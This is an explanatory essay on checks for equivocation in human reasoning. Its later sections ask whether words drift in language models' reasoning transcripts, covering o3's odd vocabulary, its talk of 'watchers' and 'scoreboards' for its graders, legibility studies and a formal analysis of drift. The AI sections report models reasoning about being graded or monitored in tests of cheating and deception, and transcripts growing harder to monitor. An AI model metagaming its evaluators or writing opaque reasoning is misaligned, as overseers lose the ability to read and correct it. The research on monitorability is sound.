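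Stripping works well on words that may be empty. In "Mergers that create G0034 succeed; this merger creates G0034", the manager can rely only on facts about mergers, which is where the argument about synergy was weak. Stripping is much worse at finding equivocation. If each word gets one letter, the argument about freedom becomes "F requires S; S requires C; so F requires C", which is valid, and the shifts in meaning are even harder to see than before. If the reasoner instead gives each occurrence of S and C its own letter, the argument becomes "F requires S; T requires C; so F requires D", which works only if S is the same as T and C the same as D. Stripping can't settle whether they are, but it shows the reasoner what to check.

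| Check | When both shifts stay hidden | When the check exposes them |
|---|---|---|
| Picture it | One picture serves for all three sentences | A new picture for each sentence |
| Trace it | One experience for each word | Repeating the question may expose "control", but hardly "security" |
| Try it on a case | A case that fits every sentence | A case with one sense of the word and not the other |
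| Ask what would differ | Asking once for each word | Asking at each occurrence |
| Reword it | Swapping in synonyms | Describing who does what to whom |
| Strip it | One letter for each word | One letter for each occurrence shows where to look |

None of the six would catch the pupil who copied "32", because they all compare words with the things they are about.

### What a picture leaves out and puts in

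A picture always has details that the sentence lacks. Readers of another essay by Yudkowsky, *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles*, compared what they pictured when they read that a man walked down the street and turned into a drugstore. One man was nearly bald with white hair, another wore a cowboy hat, and a third was walking uphill in the afternoon sun. One reader pointed out that anyone who pictures a rectangle has to give it some proportions, even if nobody has mentioned any.

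Extra details do no harm if the reasoner can set them aside, but sometimes the argument depends on them. There is a well-known false proof that every triangle has two equal sides. In a triangle ABC, let O be the point where the bisector of angle A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC. Draw perpendiculars from O to the lines AB and AC, meeting them at F and E. It is easy to prove that AF = AE and FB = EC. Adding these gives AB = AC.

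If AB and AC are unequal, O lies outside the triangle. One perpendicular then meets its side between the corners and the other meets the extension of its side, so the lengths on that second side have to be subtracted. Most people who sketch this put O inside the triangle, with E and F both on the sides, so the addition looks right. The proof doesn't specify where O is, so readers take its position from the incorrect picture.

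Feynman came close to the same mistake. According to his story, retold in *How would you have answered Richard Feynman's challenge?*, mathematicians asked him whether an orange could be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into one as big as the sun. He said it was impossible. When they told him it was a theorem, he replied that they had said an orange, which can't be cut more finely than its atoms. He was right about oranges, but the theorem, the Banach–Tarski paradox, is about an ideal ball of infinitely many points, cut into pieces so scattered that they have no defined volume. Miller, in *A pea, the Sun, and a million monkeys*, calls every step of the proof valid and the result contrary to our deepest intuitions about space. Feynman admitted that he always won this game, because if he guessed wrong he could find something the mathematicians had left out when they simplified the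 problem.

Other ideas are hard to picture. An image of an empty square fits "no gang came", "Ana never came" and "the meeting is tomorrow". There is also no picture of "most", "unless" or "probably", although an argument may depend on any of them, and an image of a thousand-sided figure looks much like a circle. Orwell did not claim that such words were empty, and he mocked writers who said that all abstract words are meaningless and that nobody can therefore fight fascism, since nobody knows what it is.

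People can think without mental images. Orwell claimed that a writer who mixes metaphors is not seeing an image of what he names, and so is not really thinking, but the second claim does not follow from the first. About one person in a hundred reports having no visual images at all, a condition called aphantasia, and several in a hundred report only faint ones. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes a study by Liu and Bartolomeo in which people with aphantasia answered questions such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. They were as accurate as everyone else, though slower on every kind of question except those about space. A person with aphantasia can't follow Orwell's advice to begin with pictures, but recalling facts about the case may serve the same purpose.

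### Do pictures slow reasoning down?

Markus Knauff and Philip Johnson-Laird reported in 2002 that easily visualised material can interfere with reasoning. Their 2003 paper, *Reasoning and the Visual-Impedance Hypothesis*, summarises the experiments. Participants judged whether conclusions followed from premises such as "The dog is cleaner than the cat" and "The ape is dirtier than the cat". The animals and the logic stayed the same while the relation changed. Other participants had rated how easily each relation called up a visual image or a spatial layout, such as positions on a line.

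| Relation | Example | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, hard to visualise | ancestor of | – | 3.5 s |
| Spatial and easy to visualise | above | 2.5 s | 3.7 s |
| Neither | smarter | 2.6 s | 3.8 s |
| Easy to visualise, not spatial | dirtier | 3.4 s | 4.5 s |

The figures are average times for correct answers. Only the relations that were easy to visualise but not spatial differed reliably from relations such as "smarter", by about 0.7 seconds. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either experiment.

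Knauff and Johnson-Laird explain the delay by distinguishing an image from a mental model, which keeps only the relations an inference needs. For "A is above B" and "B is above C", the reasoner sets A, B and C in a column and can see that A is above C. For "dirtier", the reasoner may picture a filthy ape and a slightly grubby cat, and then has to pick out the order from the other details in the image. In a brain-imaging experiment with 12 men who heard the problems through headphones, only relations like "dirtier" activated part of the visual cortex. This suggests that the men formed images, although their answers to these problems were not reliably slower in the scanner.

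If mental images cause the delay, people who don't form them should not show it. Le Clézio, Delem and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of mental images on reasoning*, gave similar puzzles to people with and without aphantasia. Those with typical imagery took longer over the easily visualised puzzles, which confirms the original finding. Aphantasia Network's *Do Mental Pictures Slow Reasoning Down?* (2026) puts their delay at about 2.4 seconds. The 47 participants with aphantasia seem to have slowed by about 1.7 seconds, but the data were too uncertain to show whether they slowed at all, or whether they slowed less than the others.

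*When Mental Images Get in the Way*, a longer article from the same organisation, divides the participants further. People with no images slowed by 1.3 seconds, and people with faint ones slowed by 2.2 seconds. The article concludes that the effect largely disappears in people without imagery, and its title includes the phrase "hidden advantage in reasoning". The study doesn't establish that, because it had only 30 people in one group and 17 in the other, and neither comparison gave a clear result. The cause of the delay is still unresolved.

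These experiments are also weak evidence against picturing as a check. Their puzzles contained no word that changed its meaning, so there was no such error for a picture to reveal. Picturing slowed people by a second or two and did not measurably reduce their accuracy, and that delay is acceptable to someone who wants to know whether "control" has changed its meaning. The findings do suggest that a bare diagram may be better than a vivid scene. For the argument about freedom, a diagram with an arrow from each controller to the person under control will show the shift at least as well as a vivid scene in the square.

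Teaching people to think spatially may help them with verbal arguments. *Spatial reasoning*, a page from a group of researchers that includes Knauff and Johnson-Laird, reports that Rob Cortes and colleagues confirmed this prediction in 2022 with high school students in Virginia. The students were not randomly assigned to their courses, so differences between those who chose the spatial course and those who did not may explain part of the result. Evidence from blind people is mixed. *Deductive Reasoning and Working Memory Skills in Individuals with Blindness* compared four groups of fifteen and found that people blind from birth reasoned less well than sighted people, while people who had lost their sight later reasoned better than blindfolded sighted people.

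### Looking for the case that doesn't fit

Trying a claim on a case has the best experimental record of the six checks, though most of the experiments are about whether people pick useful cases. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They tried to find the rule by proposing other sets of three, and he told them each time whether the set fitted. Many guessed that the numbers went up by two, tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, heard that these fitted, and confidently announced their rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students got it right at their first announcement.

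Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha explained in 1987 why these tests were useless. Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so a student who proposes only such sets will always hear "yes". The set 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was too narrow. Proposing only cases that fit the guess can reveal that it is too broad, because some of them will fail, but not that it is too narrow, and the student cannot tell in advance which it is. The case of Ana behind a line of police has the same defect as 8, 10, 12, because it fits the argument under every reading.

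Telling people to look for counterexamples has helped in some experiments but not others. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues instructed some participants in Wason's task to try to disprove their guesses. These participants proposed more sets that they expected to fail, but they were no better at finding the rule. In 1984 Michael and Margaret Gorman found that the same kind of instruction did help when participants weren't told whether their guesses were right and had to decide for themselves when they were finished.

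Tweney and colleagues had more success with a change of wording. They told participants that there were two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for sets called MED. Participants had to discover that increasing sets were DAX and all others were MED. Most found the rule at the first attempt, although the task was logically the same, probably because they looked for examples of MED and so tried sets they would not otherwise have considered. By analogy, it may be easier to describe a town where people speak freely and nobody approves their speeches than to follow the instruction "disprove that freedom requires control".

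Studies of ordinary deduction have had similar results. In 1999, Monica Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird showed that people can build counterexamples to faulty syllogisms when asked to, for instance out of paper shapes. The same year, Stephen Newstead and colleagues found little sign that people look for counterexamples unprompted.

In 1980 Asher Koriat and colleagues found that people's confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions matched their accuracy better after they wrote down a reason the answer they had chosen might be wrong. In 1984 Charles Lord and colleagues asked people with firm views on the death penalty to evaluate research about it. Telling them to be fair did little, but telling them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite reduced their bias. Neither experiment tested whether people notice that a word has changed its meaning.

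The evidence on Feynman's habit of making up examples is less encouraging. Paola Iannone and colleagues (2011) asked one group of mathematics students to make up examples of an unfamiliar concept and gave another group worked examples to read. The students who made up their own were no better at writing proofs about the concept afterwards. Feynman may have gained more from his examples because he had long practice in choosing them, or because he used them to judge whether a theorem was true rather than to prove it.

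The evidence for tracing, Peirce's question, rewording and stripping is anecdotal. Hume, Peirce, Yudkowsky and McDermott argued from examples they had chosen themselves, and they already knew what was wrong with the word in each one. Orwell argued for pictures in the same way. Such examples show that a check can expose a fault, but not how often it would help an ordinary reader find one, or how often it would make a good word look empty.

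Like most of the others, Hume's question has a further limitation, because he meant it for words that people already suspect. The Moses illusion and the question about burying the survivors suggest that people often suspect nothing. A reasoner can partly avoid this problem by choosing which words to test by their place in the argument, instead of waiting for one to sound odd. In the argument about freedom, "security" links the two premises and "control" links the second premise to the conclusion, so those are the words to reword first, however clear they seem.

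## Do words change their meaning in language models' reasoning transcripts?

People who read the reasoning transcripts of language models have reported three oddities. Some transcripts repeat words that do not belong there. For example, o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, writes "vantage illusions parted" in the middle of a chemistry problem. In others, the model uses an ordinary word in an unusual sense, such as "watchers" for whatever may be checking its answer. Some also contain unintelligible stretches of unrelated words and scraps of several languages.

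These are different kinds of evidence about drift, though researchers often discuss them all as "illegible reasoning". When "watchers" changes meaning, it still represents something, but a reader who doesn't know about the change will misread it. "Marinade", another word o3 uses often, may represent nothing, or something that no reader has worked out. Unreadable text may come from a badly configured server, in which case it is weak evidence about the model's normal reasoning.

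OpenAI does not let the public read its reasoning models' full transcripts, so outsiders know o3's transcripts mostly from extracts that OpenAI and its outside testers have published. Open-weight models are easier to study because anyone can download them, run them and read everything they write.

### "Overshadow" and "marinade"

In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested o3 for deceptive behaviour and noticed its unusual vocabulary. To find the most unusual words, they compared each word's frequency in the transcripts with its frequency in general web text. "Overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as frequent in the transcripts. At that ratio, a word that occurs once in ten million words of web text would occur about six times in every thousand words of transcript. This comparison also picks out technical terms, since "enolate" is more common in transcripts about chemistry than on the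 web, but no school subject would explain such frequent use of "overshadow".

1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on language models, had suspected that the published examples were rare, perhaps one in a thousand. The counts persuaded 1a3orn that the words were common. The words appeared even more often when o3 answered science questions than in the tests for deception. 1a3orn still pointed out that somebody selects the extracts that outsiders read.

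It is harder to tell whether the words mean anything. In one transcript, o3 writes that a rule from the developer "overshadows user instruction", which clearly means that the rule outranks the user's request. Elsewhere, o3 uses "overshadow" as a noun, as in "They may test overshadow." Readers can guess what it means there, but they can't confirm the guess. "Marinade" is even harder to interpret. It occurs 114 times in the published transcripts of one test, and 100 of those are in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Readers usually work out what an unfamiliar word means by comparing the sentences it occurs in, and a fixed phrase gives them almost nothing to compare.

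Asking o3 to explain its odd words did not reveal what they meant. Nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, gave it a string of eight of them and told it to think until it had worked them out. The model counted letters, tried ciphers and listed synonyms. It then began writing similar strings itself, repeating one 14-word phrase 14 times, but never connected them with the words it was trying to explain. This suggests that the words had no meaning that o3 could state. Schoen objects that a model may handle a word differently when it reads it in a question than when it writes it in a transcript, so the failure does not prove that the words are meaningless in transcripts.

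Schoen later reported on transcripts from an earlier version of o3, which had been trained to solve hard problems but had not yet had safety training. Repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer in these transcripts, but the text was still far from ordinary English, and some words had already taken on new senses. Some shifts in meaning therefore came before the repetition became common, so the amount of repetition is a poor guide to how much meanings have shifted.

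### Watchers, scoreboards and Redwood

The best evidence that words change their meaning comes from Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's research blog. They studied part of the reinforcement learning that improved o3's abilities, before any safety training. As this training went on, the transcripts contained more discussion of how someone might be grading or monitoring the model, with unexpected words used for this.

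To measure the change, they compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. They counted the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in transcripts from five test scenarios, and separated uses that referred to something inside the scenario's story from uses that referred to something outside it. In one scenario, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. A "scoreboard" that shows the players' points would belong to the story. If a transcript instead considers how the "scoreboard" will judge the model's honesty, the word stands for whatever grades the model. The four words were rare early in training. Later they became more common, and a larger share of their uses referred to something outside the story.

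Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that they needed extensive manual review to spot these terms. "Overshadow" is easy to find because it appears much more often than in web text and often makes no sense in context. "Scoreboard" fits naturally into a sentence about a game, so a reader can't tell from its spelling or grammar that its meaning has changed. A program can count how often the word occurs, but a person has to suspect the word first and then read the passage to decide what it refers to.

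The word "Redwood" shows how such a shift can mislead a reader. Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies AI safety. Across the five scenarios, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and in the scenario where it was most common, it appeared about once every 2,900 tokens. Its uses vary, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that they generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend).

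METR, an organisation that tests AI models, may have come across the same habit in GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. It reported that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya comment that the model might not be mistaken, since it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. The transcript contains a false belief about who wrote the test if "Redwood" means the organisation, but it may be correct if the word means roughly "safety testers".

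A word can take on a new sense without causing equivocation, as long as the sense stays the same throughout an argument. Office workers may call the finance department "upstairs" for years without confusing anyone who works there, and o3 may likewise use "scoreboard" to mean its grader throughout a transcript. The counts show that the word's use changed between checkpoints, but not that it changed in the middle of an argument.

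Some of the published extracts come closer to that. In one, o3 refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" while discussing a single scoring process, and in another it uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that such passages made it hard to answer seemingly simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in training. An evaluation normally measures a model, while training changes it, so a model that confuses the two could draw the wrong conclusion about the consequences of its answer.

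Another example is "Myself", which o3 capitalizes and often uses where English would use "I". Schoen thinks it frequently refers to the part of the system that writes the transcript, as opposed to ChatGPT, which addresses the user. Nostalgebraist reads most uses as another way to say "I" or "we". Neither reading fits every use in an extract that Schoen and Nitishinskaya publish. In it, o3 first writes "Myself (analysis channel)", naming the channel where it writes the transcript, and later "Myself as ChatGPT". It seems to use the word in two senses, although the extract's conclusion doesn't clearly depend on the change.

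This evidence is limited because it comes from one company's models and from five scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya selected for technical reasons. All five were designed to test whether a model would cheat, deceive or hold back, which encourages reasoning about graders and monitors. Words for grading may change meaning more in such settings than words for remainders or planks do in ordinary problems.

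### Text that nobody can follow

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) is the most cited evidence that unreadable transcripts are widespread. It compared 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ were the least legible. Their transcripts often slid into nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, but their final answers were coherent. Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably easier to read. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility fell as questions became harder.

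For the main test of R1, Jose used 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. R1 answered each question three times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored every transcript for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to follow. R1-Zero averaged 4.6, R1 4.3 and QwQ 3.8.

Jose also cut transcripts off once they crossed a threshold of illegibility and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible parts contribute to performance. But cutting a transcript at the first illegible passage also removes every legible passage after it, so the result does not show that the strange words themselves helped the model answer correctly.

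Nostalgebraist doubted the results for R1 because the R1 transcripts he had read were long but fluent. Several companies sell access to R1 on their own servers, and he knew that a badly configured server can make the model produce what he calls "token soup". Jose's examples, one of which begins "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", looked like that to him.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) reran Jose's code in April on servers run by Novita instead of Targon, the provider Jose had used.

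| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Transcripts scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Transcripts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Targon percentages are nostalgebraist's calculations from Jose's files. Jose's paper gives a higher share of very illegible transcripts, 29.4%, and nostalgebraist could not find out why. The Novita results are far lower than either figure. No Novita transcript scored above 5, and the few that reached 5 were merely wordy or hard to follow.

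Novita's answers were more accurate than Targon's, which suggests that Targon's server was at fault. If Novita had been running a damaged version of R1 that happened to write clearly, its answers would probably have been worse. The difference was largest on the questions where Targon's transcripts were least readable. Targon's answers to those questions were wrong 78% of the time, and Novita's 48%. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, so that does not explain the difference.

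Jose replied that this was "pretty convincing" and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still thought some of its other results were interesting, and that the results for Alibaba's models probably depended less on the provider.

Another attempt to repeat the work partly supports him on that point. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) reports that R1 again produced no garbled text, while QwQ received scores at least as bad as those in Jose's data. But the scores turned out to be a poor measure, because several other models disagreed considerably when they graded the same QwQ transcripts with the same instructions.

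One problem is that GPT-4o also gave worse scores to meaningful text. QwQ often switches into Chinese, and transcripts with more than a hundred Chinese characters were much more likely to receive a bad score. Yet when another model translated a random sample of the foreign passages, it judged nearly all of them coherent in context. Transcripts with many expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" also scored badly, although a person can follow reasoning that keeps changing direction, even if it is tiring to read. QwQ's score is repeatable, but it combines nonsense with bilingual writing and ordinary hesitation, and the average doesn't show how much of each there is.

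R1-Zero is harder to check because no company now offers convenient access to it. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's transcripts were hard to read and mixed languages, and it trained R1 partly to correct this. Jose's scores are therefore not the only evidence that the transcripts are hard to read, though they may be the only measure of how hard.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a Google DeepMind study by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), reached a much more favourable result. The model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored transcripts from 0 (unintelligible or in a different language from the question) to 4 (entirely easy to follow). The table gives the average scores as percentages of the top score.

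| Model | Developer | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 97.3% |

No transcript scored below 2. To check the grader, Emmons and colleagues deliberately damaged good transcripts, for example by replacing words with nonsense while keeping the grammar, or by imitating the strange style that Schoen and colleagues had found. The damaged transcripts scored half the maximum or less, so the grader would probably have given a low score to text like o3's "vantage illusions parted".

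The DeepMind study scored only transcripts that led to a correct answer, to avoid confusing poor ability with poor legibility. Its figures therefore describe how readable the transcripts are when the models succeed, and leave out some of the cases that matter here. In Jose's data for R1, about seven in ten of the very illegible transcripts ended in a wrong answer, and the DeepMind method would have excluded those.

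Neither grader checked whether words had changed their meaning. "The scoreboard may penalise this" is a clear English sentence, and a transcript full of such sentences could get the full 4 points even if a reader misunderstood what it was about.

### Is OpenAI the exception?

Now that R1 has largely been ruled out as an example, most of the remaining evidence for very strange transcripts comes from OpenAI's models, which Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn argue are unusual. Nostalgebraist has read transcripts from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other model families, and says that all of them are much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, so he doubts that transcripts get stranger as models become more capable. 1a3orn adds that o3 and the GPT-5 models should count as one piece of evidence, because OpenAI probably trained the later models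 partly on o3's transcripts.

1a3orn also examined DeepSeek V3.2, whose transcripts grow terser as they get longer. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, and shortened "Dog" to "Dg". Chinese expressions, such as the one for "at least", occasionally appeared in English sentences and made sense there. In another transcript, a Chinese phrase contained a wrong character that is pronounced like the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by sound. 1a3orn concludes that such text resembles a person's hurried notes. The comparison is reasonable, though hurried notes can be hard for anyone but their author to read.

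Schoen replies that developers may have trained the other families to write readable transcripts. If so, their good English is not evidence of how models write without such training. There is evidence of this training for two of the families. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on readable examples and rewarded V3.2 for keeping to one language. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it trained Claude's transcripts directly until the Claude 4.5 models, and that the later models still learned from the transcripts of earlier ones. Schoen points out that outsiders do not know what the developers of Gemini and Grok did, so the way those models write is not evidence for either side.

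Nostalgebraist objects that Schoen's view is very hard to test, because an unreadable transcript counts in its favour and a readable one can always be attributed to hidden training. He also points out that OpenAI did train o3's transcripts directly during safety training, and the repetition got worse. He remembers R1-Zero, which had no readable examples to start from, as much easier to read than o3.

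Meta's report on CWM, an open model for computer code, provides some evidence that is independent of both OpenAI and Jose's study. Meta writes that gibberish usually declines early in reinforcement learning but can increase later, especially in long software tasks. Nostalgebraist accepts that this shows training can reinforce gibberish. The report does not show how often that happens, or explain why most of the models people use seem unaffected.

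The evidence better supports nostalgebraist's view as a description of the transcripts people have been able to read. The DeepMind scores are consistent with it, and Schoen and his colleagues did not find o3's odd vocabulary in GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open model. But Schoen's claim is about what would happen without training for readability, and R1-Zero and CWM are more relevant to that than Gemini. These few cases give his claim some support but don't show that the problem is typical.

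1a3orn and Schoen also disagree about what needs explaining. 1a3orn would not be surprised if models gave ordinary words slightly more technical meanings, such as "watchers" for the grader, but says this falls far short of inventing a language. Schoen replies that nobody is claiming models invent a language. He worries that changes in meaning are enough to stop a person from recognising bad behaviour in a transcript, and he denies that the observed changes are so slight.

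The good English in other model families' transcripts is weak evidence that their words keep their meanings. People who browse a few hundred transcripts will notice "marinade", but they could easily miss that "scoreboard" has changed its meaning, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya nearly did with o3. To show that another family's words keep their meanings, researchers would have to repeat Schoen and Nitishinskaya's count by checkpoint on that family.

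### Reports on newer models

Some of o3's odd vocabulary persisted in later models. Extracts that METR published from GPT-5 and from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later programming model, still contain words such as "illusions" and "marinade". GPT-5 also began writing stray quotation marks where a sentence needs a word. But two transcripts that researchers published from GPT-5.2 contain none of o3's odd words, and Schoen describes the newer models' transcripts as much more readable in general. Two transcripts are far too few to show that the problem has gone.

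For mixed languages there are actual rates. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the document describing the model's tests, includes a measurement by Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. Apollo counted the tokens in each model's transcripts that were not in the Latin alphabet:

| Model | Share of tokens in non-Latin scripts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| A version of GPT-5.2 | 0.012% |
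| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |

That is an increase from about one token in 6,000 to one in 180. Apollo reports that the foreign words often fit the meaning of the English sentence around them and are more common when the model is stuck in a repetitive loop. When they fit, a translator could recover the meaning, as with QwQ's Chinese. The measure would miss both a French word in an English sentence and "Redwood".

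Later in 2026, researchers turned mostly to broader questions about how useful transcripts are. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examined about 84,000 transcripts from 12 models and found that weaker models got the least use out of transcripts from the best-performing and most efficient models. This might be because strong models use words in their own way or because they leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

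In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect transcripts to become less useful for monitoring as models improve, based on how well models reason without writing a transcript and how well they can control what a transcript contains. The UK's AI Security Institute drew a similar conclusion in December from its tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A model can become harder to monitor in these ways even if every word in its transcripts keeps its dictionary meaning, because it may do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

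## Why would training let a model's words drift?

Years before chatbots wrote reasoning transcripts, researchers saw words change meaning during training. In 2020 Angeliki Lazaridou, Anna Potapenko and Olivier Tieleman trained small language models to play referential games, in which one player describes a target and another picks it out. Sullivan and Koller cite this work as an early case of language drift in which word meanings shifted. If a game rewards only success, two players who both use "dog" for cats earn the same reward as two who use the word correctly.

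A model that writes a reasoning transcript is in a similar position, except that it is both the writer and the reader. It reads its own words as it computes later tokens, so it has to be able to use them, but a reward for the final answer doesn't require that anyone else can use them.

### What a reward for the answer leaves free

Sullivan and Koller turn this idea into mathematics. They treat a model as a probability distribution *π*, which gives a probability to every pair of a transcript *z* and an answer *y* for a given question *x*. They compare it with *P*, the distribution of what people would write. Nobody can calculate *P*, but the proofs only need it to exist and stay fixed. A model's language drift is then its expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human language:

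LD(*π*) = E*ₓ* [ Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) · ln( *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / *π*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of transcript and answer, and E*ₓ* is the average over the questions people ask. For each pair, the logarithm compares how likely people are to write it with how likely the model is, and a pair counts for more if people write it more often. If the model writes exactly as people do, every ratio is 1 and the drift is 0. If the model is a tenth as likely as people to write each pair that people write, the drift is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The drift is infinite if the model never writes a pair that people sometimes write.

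The first theorem is that outcome-based reinforcement learning sets no upper limit on this drift. The expected reward depends only on the probability of the correct answer, which is a sum over all the transcripts that could come before it:

*π*(*y* | *x*) = Σ*_z* *π*(*z*, *y* | *x*)

Moving probability from a clear transcript to a garbled one that ends in the same answer leaves this sum unchanged. For the proof, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that always gives the best answer but first writes the transcript people would be least likely to write. They mix the starting model with this one in proportions of 1 to *n*. As *n* grows, the expected reward never falls, while every other transcript becomes rarer. At 1 to 999, each of those transcripts has a thousandth of its original probability, which adds about 6.9 nats of drift.

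The second theorem is that drift under supervised fine-tuning does have a finite limit, set by the starting model, the examples and human language. This training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln *π*(*z*, *y* | *x*) over the example texts. If the model became extremely unlikely to write one of the examples, that example's term in the average would become very large. Suppose that one worked solution makes up 1% of the examples for a question and that the cross-entropy starts at 5 nats. As long as the average doesn't rise, 0.01 × (−ln *π*) can't exceed 5, so the model must give that solution a probability of at least *e*⁻⁵⁰⁰.

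That probability has more than two hundred zeros after the decimal point. The theorem guarantees a limit, but the limit may be far too high to keep a transcript readable. The theorem also keeps the model close to its examples, whatever language they are in, so a model that imitates transcripts in which "scoreboard" means the grader will learn to use the word that way.

Both theorems describe what the training scores allow. Sullivan and Koller count any sequence of models as a training run if the reward never falls or the cross-entropy never rises, so the theorems leave out how a learning algorithm moves from one model to the next. They accept that outcome-based training permits drift but may not cause it. They also cite an opposing hypothesis, RL's Razor, which holds that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

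### Does a more accurate model drift by definition?

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem has the most serious consequences, if they interpret it correctly. For any limit on drift, there is a looser limit under which the best possible expected reward is higher. They conclude that developers can't keep transcripts from drifting without giving up some performance, and suggest that keeping transcripts easy to monitor also requires giving up some performance.

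A small calculation casts doubt on this. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 40% of the time, that there is only one wrong answer, and that nothing in a person's transcript shows which answer will follow. A model writes its transcripts exactly as people would, but then answers correctly 99% of the time. Its drift is

0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.99) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.01) ≈ 2.09 nats.

If the model's accuracy rises to 99.9%, the drift rises to about 3.47 nats, and at 99.99% it is about 4.85 nats, even though the words in the transcripts stay the same. The increase comes from the wrong answer, which people give 60% of the time and the model almost never gives.

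A second model writes gibberish half the time and is otherwise indistinguishable from a person. It gives every human text at least half the probability it would have coming from a person, so its drift is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. On this measure, it has drifted less than the first model, which writes normal transcripts and gets the answers right.

The proof of the third theorem relies on the same effect. It assumes that people give every possible answer with some probability, however small. The ideal model never gives a wrong answer, so its drift is infinite, and would be even if it explained every answer in flawless English.

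Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but maintain that it is still language drift. Their example is a task that people mostly fail, so that human transcripts consist largely of bad reasoning that leads to wrong answers. If a model wrote the same transcripts but then gave right answers, they argue, the interpretation of those transcripts must have shifted.

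This reply works for some cases. If a model writes "so the army needs 31 buses" and then answers 32, its answer no longer follows from its words. But the words may still mean what they always did, and the model may have ignored them, like the pupil who copied "32" and filled in the working afterwards. The reply doesn't cover transcripts that leave the answer open. Someone may narrow a question to two options and guess, or reason correctly and then miscopy the last number. A model that wrote the same transcripts but guessed better or miscopied less often would count as drifting, although nobody would need to interpret its words differently.

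The theorem no longer holds if drift is measured only on the transcripts, by comparing *P*(*z* | *x*) with *π*(*z* | *x*). A model could then have zero drift and the highest possible reward by writing exactly as people do and always giving the best answer. Sullivan and Koller's definitions allow this because they don't require the answer to depend on the transcript. In a real model it often does, so readable transcripts may well reduce accuracy, but only experiments can show by how much. The first theorem still holds with this measure, because the model in its proof does write strange transcripts.

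### The cost of the dog

Sullivan and Koller also ran an experiment to test whether outcome-based training leads to more drift in practice. They expected more drift mainly on tasks that are new to the model. If the model can already do a task, training only has to make the right behaviour more frequent, but on a new task, training has to discover that behaviour, and the model may pick up new ways of writing in the process.

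Sullivan and Koller used three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, made by Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen), which had only learned to predict text. They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with written solutions, using either outcome-based reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on the solutions. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, for a total of 30 runs.

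They could not measure drift directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the transcripts. Three small instruction-trained models read the first tenth of a transcript, then the first two tenths, and so on up to nine tenths, without seeing the question. Each time, the models guessed the final answer. A guess counted as correct if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

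| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
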